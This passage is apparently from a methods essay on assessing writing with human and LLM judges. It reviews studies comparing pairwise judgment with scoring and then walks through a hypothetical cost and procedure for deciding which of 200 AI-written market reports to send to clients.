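A model can also learn to compare before it learns to score. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, trained a small Llama model to pick the better of two essays by learners of English, then trained it to score grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They tested eight versions of this method against a baseline that learned only to score. When they chose the best version for each of 15 test runs, agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa) rose by an average of 0.012. This overstates the gain, because they chose the best versions after seeing the test results. Of the 24 averages they report, one for each version on each trait, only 4 beat the baseline, and no version beat it on all three traits.

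The pairs in this experiment came from the same human scores that the model later learned to predict, so they added no new information. New comparisons made by people might help more. For now, *Pair2Score* gives an overseer little reason to add a comparison stage to a scoring system.

Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, did the reverse and added scores to comparisons. A small language model judged 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. For each article, it made 240 judgments to compare every pair in both orders and another 16 to score each summary once. A statistical model combined the comparisons and scores, giving a score more weight when the judge was more certain of it. Adding the scores raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.423 to 0.432, a small gain for about 7%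 more judgments.

Scores on a fixed scale could also supply the zero point that comparisons lack, though Fathullah and Gales did not test this use. But a pass mark based on that zero point would depend on how severe the judge is, so anchors that experts have approved are a safer basis.

### A worked example with 200 reports

The following procedure is an untested illustration. Suppose a company has 200 AI-written market reports that answer similar questions, each about 2,000 words long, and must decide which ones to send to clients.

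Two experts first read 30 earlier reports and sort them by whether they were good enough to send. From the ones they agree on, they choose four anchors, two that were just good enough and two that just missed. They also write a short list of disqualifying faults:

- a source that doesn't exist
- a figure that its cited source doesn't support
- a calculation error that changes a conclusion
- a failure to answer the client's question
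- a recommendation that would break the law

A judge checks every report for the five faults and opens the sources. One confirmed fault fails a report, however good the rest of it is. Suppose the judge flags one fault in each of 40 reports, and a second judge confirms 30 of those faults. The second judge also rechecks a random 20 of the 160 unflagged reports and finds no faults. This is only a rough check, because even if 20 of the 160 contained a missed fault, the sample would have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

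Judges compare each of the remaining 170 reports with eight randomly chosen reports, one anchor that was just good enough and one that just missed. That makes 680 comparisons between reports and 340 with anchors. Judges write a one-sentence explanation only for comparisons with an anchor, so every report gets two reasons and nobody has to collate a thousand explanations. Each anchor takes part in 85 comparisons, so its position is much more certain than any single report's. The pass line is the average score of the four anchors.

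Ten comparisons are too few to decide reliably whether reports near the pass line should pass. Suppose the reports' scores have a standard error of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.28, which gives an SSR of 0.70, and the pass line falls in the middle. About 71 reports will lie within one standard error of the line. Even a report just outside that band has roughly a one-in-six chance of belonging on the other side of the line.

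Experts review those 71 reports and another 9 with unusually inconsistent results. Two experts read each report alongside the anchors, decide separately whether it is good enough, and give reasons that name specific passages. If they disagree on, say, 20 reports, a third expert decides those.

| Stage | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing anchors: 30 reports, 2 experts | 60 | 7 |
| Fault check: 200 reports, 5 faults | 1,000 | 67 |
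| Second check: 40 flagged faults, and 5 faults in 20 other reports | 140 | 10 |
| Comparison: 680 between reports, 340 with anchors | 1,020 | 227 |
| Expert review: 80 reports, 2 experts, 20 deciding votes | 180 | 30 |
| Total | 2,400 | about 340 |

The hours are based on a reading speed of 300 words a minute, 20 minutes for a full fault check, 5 minutes to recheck one flagged fault and 10 minutes for an expert's verdict. Comparison takes two-thirds of the total because judges read each report about ten times, although rereading a familiar report would be somewhat faster.

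Benchmark rating would take much less time. With a few more anchors at higher and lower levels, two judges could each place all 170 reports on the scale. At 8 minutes per report, that takes 45 hours instead of 227 and reduces the total to about 160 hours. The company would lose some detail in the ranking and would have to check whether the judges were bunching reports in the middle of the scale or whether one was harsher than the other. If the company only needs to know which reports to send, benchmark rating is probably the better choice.

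An autograder could make the comparisons instead, but it might favour reports that sound confident or come from its own model family. The company would therefore need people to repeat a sample of the comparisons, especially those with anchors.

The list of faults will always be incomplete, so judges need a way to report a serious fault that isn't on it. Suppose a judge notices that a report treats a forecast as a measured result. If an expert agrees that this should disqualify a report, the company adds it to the list and gets a yes/no verdict on it for each of the other 169 reports.
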